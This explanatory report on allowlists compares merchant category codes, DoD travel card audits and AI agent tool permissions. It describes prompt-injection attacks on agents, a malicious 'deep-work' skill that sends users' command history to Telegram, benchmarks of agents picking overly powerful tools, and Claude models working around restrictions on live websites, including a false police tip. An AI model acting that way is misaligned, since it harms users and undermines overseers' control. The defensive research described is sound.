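One way to build the list is to predict the tools from each task's description before the agent starts. Yan and colleagues found that such a list can be too narrow in some places and too broad in others. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for wider permissions than the user intended.

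A list built from records of an agent's behaviour would permit tools that the agent used but did not need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool was enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, replaced observation with experiments. Like *Aletheia*, their system, PRISM, runs a task again with some of the tools removed, using a sandbox, a test environment that it can reset. The need for a tool is the difference it makes to the chance of success:

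need for tool *t* = P(success with *t*) − P(success without *t*)

The other available tools stay the same in both runs. Whether a tool is needed can depend on which others are available, so PRISM also tests removing many tools at once, which identifies tools that can replace each other.

In one example, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. With all 47 of its tools available, it ran terminal commands in 31% of its attempts, so a list based on frequent use would include the terminal. But removing the terminal made no clear difference to its success rate, because the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

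Testing every combination of tools would take far too long, so PRISM makes 512 test runs for each set of tasks and trains a model to predict the results for the untested combinations. It then groups tasks with similar needs into roles, each with its own list of tools. More roles allow tighter lists, but adding another soon brings little benefit. PRISM stops at about that point, which was about seven roles on average. When a new task arrives, another model assigns it a role from its description. If that model's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two likeliest roles share, and the user has to approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

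Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three public benchmarks, with 160 tools in total. The table compares PRISM with three other ways of granting tools.

| Method | Average tools available | Tasks completed | Reachable damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Roles based on call records | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Hand-written policies | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

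PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%. Task completion, measured by the benchmarks' own checks, was 1.2 percentage points lower than with all the tools, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The roles based on call records left out tools that tasks needed only occasionally and kept dangerous tools that agents had used often.

"Reachable damage" is the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after gaining control of one permitted tool. High-risk tools are those that can do something irreversible or leak data. The researchers mapped the tools, linking two when the output of one could serve as input to the other. They calculated the score from this map, assuming the attacker starts from the worst possible place, so it does not count actual attacks or the harm they would do.

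In a test of 486 prompt injection attacks, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases when it had access to all tools. PRISM reduced this to 6.1%, and most of the remaining failures came from tasks needing a tool that could make changes.

These results come from simulated environments and four models released in 2024, so the success rates may not hold for current agents. PRISM also depends on future tasks resembling the ones already tested. As new kinds of work arrive, more tasks will fail or require the user's approval until someone repeats the experiments.

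PRISM chooses an agent's tools once, before the task begins. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows them further during the task. The paper describes two opposite failures, in which an agent keeps permissions it does not need or fails to use a tool it does need. According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM works out and verifies what each tool does before the agent runs, then filters the available tools at every step. For example, an agent that has to read an invoice and then pay it could have no payment tool while it is reading, so instructions hidden in the invoice could not trigger a payment at that step.

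This resembles a server's separate lists for start-up and service, except that a server's phases are fixed in its code, while an agent's steps depend on what it finds along the way. The filter therefore has to determine what each step requires. If it restores the payment tool while the hidden instructions are still in the agent's context, the agent may follow them.

### Why lists grow too wide

Even a good method of building lists makes no difference if people leave broad permissions in place. On GitHub, a workflow is a set of jobs that runs automatically for a project, such as testing every proposed change to its code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects and found that 99.8% had more access than they should.

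The researchers meant that the workflows could change the project as well as read it. They thought most testing and publishing jobs had no reason to change a project's code. GitHub gave every workflow permission to do so by default, so the figure largely reflects how rarely project owners changed that default. The sample included only projects whose workflows had updated the project or used GitHub's programming interface, so it was not random. The excess access still mattered because 97% of the projects ran at least one add-on from a creator GitHub had not verified, and a flaw in such an add-on could let an attacker alter the project.

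*Granite* (2025) reports a lower figure from a later sample, finding unnecessary permissions in 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from GitHub's most popular projects. The two studies counted different things in different kinds of project, so the gap between their figures does not measure progress. But in 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default for new organizations and personal projects, which removes the excess without requiring each owner to act.

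Rossi and colleagues say that most programs in everyday use install a loose filter when they start and rarely change it afterwards. Defaults only partly explain this. Developers often do not know which calls their programs make, they are under pressure to release software quickly, and dividing a program into phases with separate filters takes work. A tight list can also break a program long after its release.

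Reusing one list for many tasks has a similar effect. If an assistant needs to read bug reports today, change code tomorrow and send an email next week, a permanent list has to include all three. The user could approve each addition when it's needed, but Parkinson and colleagues expect that people will often approve broad access so they can get on with their work. Few developers seem to have dealt with this problem. In *The Perils of Agency*, only nine of the 35 participants restricted which data and tools their agents could use.

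A regular review can remove some of the excess. The reviewer compares the list with recent records to find unused entries, then removes any that the written scope does not mention. If an unused entry covers a rare but genuine need, such as an annual purchase or a server upgrade, the reviewer can take it off the permanent list and grant it again for the day of the job.

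## Checking whether the category labels are true

Before relying on a category, the person in charge should find out who assigns its labels, whose claims they rely on, and what anyone could gain from a false label.

| Label | Who assigns it | On whose word | Possible gain from a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| System call number | The program that makes the call | Nobody's, because the kernel acts on the number | None |
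| Merchant category code | The shop's bank | Mostly the shop's, or a sales agent's | Lower fees, or card payments for goods that banks refuse |
| "Read-only" hint on an AI tool | The tool's author | The author's | Fewer approval prompts |
| Description of an AI tool | The tool's author | The author's | More use by agents, or access to data under a harmless name |

A merchant code describes the shop, and a payment goes through in the same way even if the code is wrong. A system call number instead determines which operation runs, so a program that wants to open a file but sends the number for reading the clock gets the time.

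When an AI agent asks for a tool called `read_report`, the software runs whatever code is registered under that name, so the agent cannot run a different tool in its place. But the tool's author chose the name, and it may not describe everything the code does. For example, the code may delete the report after reading it.

A self-reported label does little harm if something enforces it. OpenBSD's kernel, for example, restricts a program to the operations it has pledged, although the program can pledge more than it needs. Nothing enforces merchant codes or tool descriptions this way, so someone has to check them.

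### Honest errors in merchant codes

An acquirer can follow every rule and still give a shop a code that misleads the card issuer. Zmuda gives the example of a giant store that sells tyres, prescriptions, milk and life insurance. Visa lets such a merchant use one code or several, so two stores that sell the same goods can have different codes. A card that permits only pharmacies might work at the prescription counter in one store and fail in the other.

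Merchants must use specific codes for transactions at fuel pumps and cash machines and for sales of foreign currency, whatever else they sell. A separate business on shared premises may also need its own code, but Visa's manual gives two different tests for this. One passage requires a separate code if the business has its own name, area or tills, while a later passage requires one only if it has all three. A coffee counter with its own till but no name of its own would need a separate code only under the first test.

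A correct code can also become wrong as a business changes. In one of Visa's examples, a beauty salon opens a spa at the back of the building, and the spa eventually brings in more money than the salon. The merchant should then move the whole business to the spa code, or give the spa its own code and card terminal. Visa "strongly recommends" periodic reviews of merchants' codes but does not require them, so an old code may stay in place long after it stops being accurate.

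New kinds of business cause errors on a larger scale. When charging networks for electric vehicles spread, no code existed for them, and Zmuda reports that some acquirers filed the chargers under 4900, the code for utilities. If a haulage company's cards worked only at fuel pumps (5542), its drivers could not have used them at these chargers. Adding 4900 to the allowlist would have fixed this, but it would also have let drivers pay their home electricity bills with the cards.

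The card networks later introduced code 5552 for vehicle charging, but chargers are being switched to it slowly. The acquirer has to reclassify the merchant, and often someone must then send the new setting to the terminal. The charging station's owner has no financial reason to start this process, because the wrong code causes problems only for other people's cards. Zmuda, whose company sells card controls, recommends recording the code and the decision for every payment, so that a miscoded charger shows up as a pattern of refusals.

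Another check is to compare the merchant's name with its category code. If the two conflict, Visa requires the merchant to add words to the name that explain its business. A car park called John's Farm, for example, must appear on statements as "John's Farm Parking". A payment whose name and code still conflict is worth reviewing. This helps to find mistakes, but a dishonest merchant can supply a false name to match its false code.

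### Deliberately false merchant codes

Merchants have at least two reasons to report the wrong category. A business in a risky category can avoid that category's higher fees by posing as a safe one, as Yeh, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions*, a study by Visa's research arm. Others, such as a gambling site operating where online gambling is illegal, want to hide what they sell.

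In 2021, two men were sentenced to prison for disguising marijuana sales as purchases of other goods. Many US banks refused card payments for marijuana, but a large delivery company wanted to accept them. According to *Two Architects Of Fraudulent Scheme Sentenced For Processing Over $150 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Hamid Akhavan and Ruben Weigand worked with people at the company to hide the sales behind more than a dozen false merchants. These merchants claimed to sell products such as dog supplies, diving gear and face cream. The category codes on the payments included freight and trucking, music shops, cosmetics shops, department stores and stenographic services.

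More than $150 million of marijuana sales went through this way. The scheme deceived almost everyone in the payment chain, including Visa, Mastercard and the banks that issued the customers' cards. A jury convicted Akhavan and Weigand of bank fraud in March 2021. In June the judge sentenced Akhavan to 30 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $17.2 million. Weigand was sentenced to 15 months and ordered to forfeit about $384,000.

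The false codes were meant to deceive banks, but they would also have defeated a company's allowlist. A card that worked only at freight companies would have paid for some of this marijuana. The false merchants also had websites that matched their stories, so a bank employee who looked one up would have found evidence that seemed to support the code but came from the same people.

The person who vouches for a merchant may also profit from a false label. *CEO Of Credit Card Processing Company Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019) describes the indictment of the former head of a sales agency, which finds merchants and submits their applications for card processing. Prosecutors alleged that the agency created about 26 sham merchants to hide a telemarketer whose services the bank prohibited, and that it kept roughly a third of the telemarketer's card sales in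 return. They also alleged that when the payment processor demanded the closure of a sham account, the agency quickly replaced it with another. These accusations are not court findings, but if they are accurate, the bank was relying on an agent that earned more by deceiving it than by checking the applications honestly.

### Finding false codes in payment records

Banks can check a merchant by examining its website, buying something from it or visiting its premises. Yeh and colleagues considered these methods too expensive to use across a whole card network and also raised privacy concerns, so they trained a model to predict a merchant's category from its payment records.

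The model used the merchant's daily activity over two and a half years, including the number of payments, their average size and how many the banks declined. It also used data on which known merchants shared the merchant's customers. A shop can claim another trade's code fairly easily, but acquiring that trade's customers and pattern of sales is harder.

The data covered 71,668 merchants in 56 categories. For merchants not in its training data, the model's top prediction matched the recorded category about 81% of the time, and its top five predictions included that category about 95% of the time.

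To test whether the model could detect false category codes, the researchers took about 14,334 merchants and gave a random 10% of them false codes. The system flagged a merchant if its reported category was not among the ten the model ranked most likely. It flagged 1,455 merchants and caught 81% of the false codes. About 80% of the flags were correct, and the other 291 were for merchants whose codes the researchers had not changed.

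A real network may contain a much smaller share of false codes, which would make each flag less reliable. Let *p* be the share of merchants with false codes, *r* the share of those that the system catches, and *f* the share of honest merchants that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the test, *r* was about 0.81. The system wrongly flagged 291 of about 12,900 honest merchants, so *f* was about 0.0226. In the table, both rates stay fixed and only how common false codes are varies.

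| Share of merchants with false codes | False codes among 14,334 merchants | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,433 | 1,164 | 291 | 80% |
| 1% | 143 | 116 | 320 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 12 | 323 | 3% |

If 1% of merchants had false codes, nearly three out of four flagged merchants would be honest. The flags would still help an investigator, who would have to check about four merchants to find one false code instead of about 100, but they would be a poor reason to decline a payment automatically. On a network of a million merchants, the system would produce about 30,000 flags, which would take about 30,000 hours to investigate at one hour per case, the figure Yeh and colleagues use.

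The catch rate of 81% is also weak evidence about real liars, because it depends mostly on the rule of flagging any merchant whose stated category is outside the model's top ten. A model that ranked the 56 categories at random would leave out the false category chosen by the researchers 46 times in 56, so it would catch about 82% of the false codes, but it would also flag about 82% of the honest merchants. The trained model caught a similar share of false codes while flagging only about 2% of honest merchants.

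Merchants that lie about their category don't choose one at random. A merchant might claim a category whose customers and sales resemble its own, and the rule would miss the lie if that category was among the model's ten most likely. Similar trades were hard to tell apart even when merchants were honest. The sales patterns of restaurants, for example, overlapped with those of grocery shops and fast-food outlets. A lying merchant may also be too new to have much of a record. If the original data included merchants with false categories, the test counted them as honest, so some of the 291 merchants recorded as false alarms may have been correctly flagged.

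When the study appeared, Visa was adding the model to its fraud detection system. A company that gives its staff cards does not have the network's records, so it cannot run such a model. But it usually has far fewer merchants to check, so it can compare a sample of receipts with the codes and visit or call the merchants where it spends the most.

### Hints supplied with AI tools

Many AI agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. The provider of the tools runs a program called a server, which sends the agent's software a list of tools with their names and descriptions. The provider can also attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

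- **Read-only:** the tool does not change anything.
- **Destructive:** its changes may delete or overwrite something, rather than only add to it.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the same call has no further effect.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside systems, such as the web.

The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains on its blog that software should assume a tool without hints can make destructive changes and reach outside systems. With this cautious default, a missing hint leads to some extra approval prompts for the user. A hint that wrongly describes a tool as safe is more dangerous, because the agent's software may then run the tool without asking anyone.

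The Model Context Protocol tells software not to trust a tool's labels, which it calls hints, unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, goes further and says software should never use hints from an untrusted server to make decisions about using a tool. While the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how software could use a flag it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each application decide how much weight to give it.

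According to the project, most applications treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it. Someone who installs a server to try one tool may therefore be trusting what its author says about all its other tools.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers and found that 58.8% had no hints from their authors. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had none.

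A larger census suggests that some hints come from templates. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the hints on 98,291 tools in July 2026. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one hint. Only 3.1% of all tools carried a meaningful warning that they were destructive. The researchers did not run the tools, so the census cannot show which hints were true.

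In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how often the hints are wrong. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and used language models to review the code behind 366 tools that a search program had flagged as possibly destructive. The models classified 269 of them as destructive, meaning the tools could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

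After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 5.4% of destructive tools carried a hint that they were safe and would run without the server asking for confirmation. The search program had missed most of the destructive tools in the repositories, and including those raised the estimate to at least 10.6%.

The true rate could be higher, because Yao and colleagues left out wrongly labelled tools whose servers did ask for confirmation. It could also be lower, because some of the hints may have been right. People who checked a sample of the models' judgments thought some of the "destructive" actions were harmless or easy to reverse.

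The estimate is the share of destructive tools that carry a safe label, but someone who relies on the hints needs to know what share of the tools labeled safe are destructive. That share depends on how many harmless tools there are, just as the reliability of a flag on a merchant depends on how many merchants are honest.

### Comparing descriptions with behaviour

AI agents choose tools largely by reading their descriptions, and people building allowlists often do the same. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of tools from 2,214 servers with their code. Their system asked a language model both whether the description and code matched and whether they conflicted, because the wording of the question influenced the answer. If the two answers disagreed, the system used a further question to decide.

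The system reported a mismatch in 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%, and in at least one tool on 35% of the servers. Some of these tools did more than their descriptions disclosed:

- A tool for converting "local" PDF files sent them to an outside service.
- A tool that was supposed only to repeat a message added a secret key to its reply.
- A tool for placing orders on a financial exchange promised to ask for the user's approval, but submitted the order without asking.

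Many mismatches would not affect an allowlist in this way. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code could do. For example, a tool described as searching local and cloud files might search only local ones. It may fail at its task, but it doesn't give the agent extra access. Undisclosed side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, made up 24.8%. Shi and colleagues note that developers can cause mismatches by accident, for example by changing the code and forgetting to update the description.

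The 9.93% may also include many false alarms. In a test on 400 tools, the researchers' system found 192 of the 197 real mismatches and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 203 accurate descriptions. Most tools in the large collection had accurate descriptions, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. If the rates from the test held there, about a third of the 1,907 reports would be wrong, and the true share of mismatches would be nearer 8% of the tools that had descriptions.

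*SkillScope* examined agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with code, that teach an AI agent to do a particular job. One skill, "deep-work", offers to record and chart a user's periods of concentrated work. When the user asks for the chart, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the user's computer and a history of the commands typed on it.

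The researchers' system first looked for actions that didn't seem to fit a skill's stated purpose. It then generated tasks that a user might set and checked each suspicious action against them. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, it found suspicious actions in 8,328 and confirmed excessive ones in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total.

In most of these skills, the excess came at least partly from the written instructions, so reading only the program code would miss many of the problems. About 55% of the 6,590 skills performed unneeded operations, such as running commands, and 45% collected or sent data that the task did not call for. The 9.6% figure is not exactly a rate of false labels, because an action can fit a skill's stated purpose and still go beyond what one user asked for.

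Here the researchers also checked their results by hand, which gives better evidence than projecting from a test set. In a test on 200 skills, their system wrongly flagged 6 of 100 harmless ones. At that rate, more than half of the 6,590 findings would have been false alarms. But when the researchers inspected a sample of 300 findings, they estimated that about 94% were correct. The harmless skills in the test were probably harder to judge than most of those in the marketplaces. The same could be true of Shi and colleagues' test, so the estimate of 8% is rough as well. Inspecting a random sample of an automatic checker's flags would help its users decide how far to trust it.

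In the study by Shi and colleagues, about 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so a reviewer who finds one false description should check the same author's other tools early.

### Labels that change after the check

A label that was true when checked can become false later. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised, and that two in five had done so silently. Another 370 had moved to a different internet host while keeping the same name. The registry does not keep versions of the tool definitions that agents depend on, so users have no official record to compare with the current definitions.

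If a tool runs on the user's own machine, the user can keep the version that the reviewer approved and repeat the review before updating. The agent's software can also store a copy of each approved description and block the tool if the description changes. Neither precaution is enough for a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the owner can change the code without changing the description.

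In that case, it is safer to restrict what the tool can do than to rely on its label. If a tool claims only to read a company's bug reports, the company can give it a login that cannot change them. The tool then couldn't change the reports even if its "read-only" hint were false, though it could still copy them elsewhere unless the company also limited where it could send data. The project behind MCP similarly recommends network controls or an isolated environment wherever a user needs a guarantee.

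## Testing for misuse inside permitted categories

An agent can misuse what the list permits even if every label is accurate, so that the grocery code always means a grocery shop and a tool called `send_email` only sends email. Checking labels won't find this misuse, so the tester has to work out the worst action each permitted category allows.

The obvious way for the courier to misuse the grocery card is to buy dinner for their own family. Gift cards are a more serious problem because many supermarkets sell them for other shops, so a courier could use a grocery purchase to buy clothes or electronics. Cash can be used even more widely, and a tool that runs shell commands similarly allows many different actions on a computer. The tester should look for such categories first, because permitting one of them can make the list's other restrictions ineffective.

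A test could go as follows:

1. For each permitted category, write down the most harmful action that would carry a true label.
2. Try it with harmless stand-ins, such as a $5 gift card, an invented customer record or an outside mailbox that the tester owns.
3. Record whether anything stopped the action, whether anyone noticed it, and how long that took.
4. Repeat the test with two or more permissions used together.
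5. Check past records to see how often people or programs misuse the category without any prompting.

The first four steps show how bad misuse could be and the last shows how common it is, so an allowlist can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In operating systems too, a program that an attacker has taken over can often do serious harm using only its permitted system calls. The best records of everyday misuse, however, come from payment cards.

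### Casino charges on military travel cards

The US Defense Department gives its staff cards for official travel. It uses a blocklist, which blocks some merchant codes and permits the rest, but like someone writing an allowlist, it must permit or refuse each code as a whole.

*DoD Cardholders Used Their Government Travel Cards for Personal Use at Casinos* (2015), an audit of the card program by the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), covers the year to June 2014. Cardholders made about 20 million transactions that year, worth $3.4 billion, including 24,119 at US casinos, worth $3.26 million. The department could not simply block casinos, because many have hotels and restaurants that employees may use on official trips.

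To find the personal spending, the auditors set aside all casino transactions under $100 and looked for warning signs in the rest. These included:

- a charge when the employee was not on an official trip
- cash withdrawals larger than the allowance for the whole trip
- purchases of gambling chips or similar items
- several withdrawals or large purchases on the same day
- a charge in a state that was neither the employee's home nor the destination

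Weaker signs, such as a withdrawal of more than $300 or a charge on a holiday, counted only alongside another sign. The auditors concluded that 4,437 transactions, worth $952,258, were likely personal. These made up 18% of the casino transactions and 29% of the money.

These figures are estimates. Managers confirmed personal use by seven cardholders whom the auditors examined closely, but the auditors did not choose those cardholders at random. Some of the other transactions may have been legitimate, but the $100 threshold also left out any smaller personal charges.

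Most of the warning signs depend on information that a merchant code doesn't contain, such as travel orders and allowances. The department had this information, but many of the coordinators who oversaw the cards had no access to the travel systems that held it.

Declined transactions were another useful sign, and six of the seven cardholders whom the auditors examined had them. One Army Reserve sergeant made 83 transactions worth $16,415 at a casino less than nine miles from his home, mostly when he was not on official travel. Citibank, which issued the card, also declined 90 of his attempts. On one day in 2013 he withdrew $204, then tried for another $204, $184, $164 and so on down to $104, all within 13 minutes.

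The auditors wanted coordinators to review the report of declined transactions every month. The head of the travel office disagreed, saying the report was not a workable way to find personal use and would take too long to read. The office later changed its position. Its training presentation *Executing a Successful Government Travel Charge Card Program* (Lynn and Harrison, 2026) lists declined transactions among the reports that coordinators must run monthly, partly to identify attempted misuse.

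The 2015 audit also found 900 transactions, worth $96,576, at adult entertainment venues. Many of these venues can get around the department's blocked codes by using codes for bars, restaurants or cash machines. Some of this spending is therefore an example of the false labels discussed earlier, whereas an employee can spend money on gambling at a casino hotel whose code is accurate.

### Why flagged transactions led to no action

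In late 2014, during the first audit, the auditors sent the military services lists of suspicious transactions. Some coordinators took no action on charges at adult venues because the cardholder had been on an official trip at the time, so travel status became another category used in place of the purpose of the spending.

DoD OIG's *DoD Officials Did Not Take Appropriate Action When Notified* (2016) followed up on 30 of the cardholders with the most suspicious spending. Managers had not adequately reviewed these cases or acted to prevent further misuse. The department's policy was not clear enough about what managers should do when they found misuse.

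By the next audits, the department had a data-mining system from Visa that checked every transaction against rules and gave risky ones a higher score. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (January 2025) gives several reasons why this system often led to no action.

Some rules were out of date. The office had not added any newly identified casinos since it set up the casino rules in 2018. Global Cash Access, which had supplied over 30% of the casino cash machines found in the first audit, changed its name to Everi, and the rules no longer matched it. They missed 1,666 Everi transactions worth $237,950 in 15 months.

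**Other rules flagged too many transactions.** Overlapping rules gave the highest risk score to more than 215,000 cash withdrawals in one year, although officials agreed that withdrawals were not the riskiest transactions. Reviewers opened only 22,518 cases on individual cards that year, so they could not have looked at all the top-scoring withdrawals even if they had reviewed nothing else.

**Many reviewers could not see the flags.** Of the 167 large units that had to use the system for individual cards, 56 had no active account at any time in those 15 months, and neither did 199 of the 214 units responsible for shared accounts. As a result, nobody did the required review in the system for 3.9 million transactions worth $1.2 billion.

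Reviewers were supposed to close cases within about a month, but the system alerted higher-level officials to unfinished cases only after 365 days. The travel office had chosen the 365-day period to reduce the number of cases that reached it.

One Air Force cardholder made 23 transactions totaling $10,633 at two Maryland casinos in 2023. The cardholder's commander learned of them only after the auditors asked the Air Force to search for Everi. The coordinator then in charge of that part of the program oversaw 386,559 cardholders and had not known that the system existed.

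A flag leads to action only if the rule is current, the score puts the transaction near the top, a reviewer can open it, and someone makes sure the reviewer finishes. If each step worked independently 80% of the time, only about 41% of the misuse would lead to action. A tester should therefore make a suspicious test purchase and follow it through to a decision, because checking that the system raised a flag tests only the first part of the process.

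Some of the January audit's evidence of "likely misuse" is unconvincing. The audit included 3,246 charges at bars on public holidays and around sporting events, worth $112,485, but the average charge was about $35, which could be an ordinary meal for someone travelling that day. The evidence on app purchases was stronger. Reviewers had judged 149 purchases from Google improper, and the system had missed another 6,139. The department has since blocked a merchant code to stop many of these purchases. Blocking worked better here than it would at casinos, because travellers had little or no official need for games and video subscriptions.

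The second part of DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025), published in November, examined Citibank's system for managing the cards. It found that the people who oversee the cards had inadequate guidance and training, and that the system lacked a working audit trail report, which Citibank's contract required. The auditors said these weaknesses put $6.4 billion at risk. That figure is the program's total spending in fiscal year 2023, according to the General Services Administration's *DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025), so it is not an estimate of misuse.

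The department's rules already required coordinators to run certain reports every month. Lynn and Harrison describe a March 2026 change that requires managers to monitor whether coordinators use the reports.

### How much the casino spending mattered

In response to the 2016 audit, a deputy assistant secretary said misuse made up less than 0.04% of travel card spending and less than 0.03% of transactions. This is consistent with the first audit, whose figures for casinos and adult venues add up to about 0.031% of spending and 0.027% of transactions. Officials had also pointed out in 2015 that cardholders had to pay for personal charges themselves. Government Executive's *Pentagon Employees Are Still Flashing Purchase Cards at Casinos, Strip Clubs* reports that some in the industry also argue that casino complexes host legitimate business entertainment.

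The auditors answered that they had looked only at cardholders referred from the earlier audit, so their figures did not measure personal use across the whole program. They also said the reply played down other risks. Many of the cardholders had security clearances, and gambling debts or dishonesty could make them a security concern.

The 0.04% figure compares the misuse with all spending, including every flight and ordinary hotel. Someone deciding whether to permit casinos needs the rate within the casino category, where about 18% of transactions were likely to be personal.

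There were about 4,437 out-of-scope transactions and 19,682 legitimate ones, or roughly 0.23 out-of-scope transactions for each legitimate one. Under the earlier cost rule, permitting casinos is worthwhile if refusing a legitimate charge does at least 23% as much harm as allowing a personal one. A refused hotel payment can leave a traveller without a room, while the cardholder normally pays for the gambling. On those assumptions, the department was probably right to keep casino hotels available.

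The case for allowing withdrawals from casino cash machines is weaker. A traveller who needs cash can usually get it elsewhere, so refusing these withdrawals would block little official spending. In 2015 the auditors recommended that the department consider having Citibank block particular casinos, which would avoid blocking the whole category.

### AI agents under attack

An employee who misuses a card usually acts for personal gain, but an AI agent may misuse a tool because of prompt injection, a form of the confused deputy problem. For such attacks, the worst action the tools permit matters more than how the agent normally behaves.

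*AgentDojo* (2024) included an early test of tool lists. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues simulated tasks such as handling email, managing a bank account and booking travel, and planted instructions in the data the agent would read. One defence, the tool filter, had the model choose the tools it needed before it saw any of this data, then withheld the rest. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, the agent had no tool for sending email, so a planted instruction to forward messages could not succeed.

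The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. However, in about 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs a payment tool, and an attacker can try to change the recipient. No list of tools can block that attack and still let the agent pay the bill.

The 17% is the share of attacks that a perfectly chosen list would still permit, and the 7.5% is how often attacks succeeded against one model. The second figure can be lower because the model sometimes ignores the planted instructions. It can also change with a different model or a more persuasive attacker, even if the list stays the same.

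More recent work has found similar results. In the *Ajar* tests from 2026, allowlists of exactly the tools each task required still permitted 16% of the attacks. Most of PRISM's remaining failures likewise came from tasks that needed a tool for making changes. Better lists block many attacks, but about one in six seems to depend on tools the agent needs.

A tester can estimate this share for a new agent without running the model. For each task, the tester lists the tools the task needs and the harm an attacker might want to cause, then checks whether those tools would be enough to cause that harm. Doing this well takes longer than one might expect, and the estimate is a minimum, because an attacker may find a way to use a tool that the tester didn't think of.

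### AI agents that nobody is attacking

An agent can also use more power than it needs without any outside interference. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, the benchmark that Parkinson and colleagues cited. It has 544 scenarios in areas such as business, healthcare and computer infrastructure.

In each scenario, the agent has a task and six tools, three with limited powers and three with broader ones. An agent that has to look up a meeting, for example, might choose between a tool that only reads the calendar and one that can search the user's whole workspace, including email and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task by itself, so the agent never needed a broader one.

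The agent gets up to five turns. The narrow tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent can retry the same tool, switch to another narrow tool, or use a broader one. The main score is the share of scenarios in which it uses a broader tool while it still has an untried narrow one.

The results for eleven models ranged from about 3% to 65%, with six above 30%. The table shows six of the eleven, with separate results for two kinds of excess: skipping a safety check, and affecting more people or systems than the task involves.

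| Model | All scenarios | Skipping a safety check | Affecting too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 31.8% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Newer models have replaced several of these, so the table is more useful for showing how widely models can differ than for choosing one today.

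GPT-5.2 used a broader tool much more often after narrow tools failed. Of the 53 scenarios in which it used one, it did so immediately in only 5, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If the tools had always worked, the measured rate might have been about 1% instead of nearly 10%. Tests of agents should therefore include tool failures.

It is debatable how serious these late switches are. After two failures, a person might try a more powerful tool too, and some users would be glad to have the job done. But a connection error is no reason to expect that administrator access will help. ToolPrivBench also uses simulated tools and counts every unnecessary use of a broader tool equally, whatever harm it could do. Its score is best treated as a measure of the agent's habits and combined with an estimate of the damage they could cause.

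Similar behaviour has occurred on real websites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on live sites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* reported in October that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

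The agent had permission to use the web, and its actions were web browsing. But that category includes reading a page, filling in a form and sending a statement to the police. Whoever granted the permission was presumably thinking of reading pages and perhaps filling in forms. A tester who looked for the worst thing an agent could do with a browser would soon have found forms for contacting the police, spending money or taking on legal obligations.

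Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Removing the whole category prevents similar incidents in those tests, but it also rules out any evaluation that needs the real web.

### Training agents to use less power

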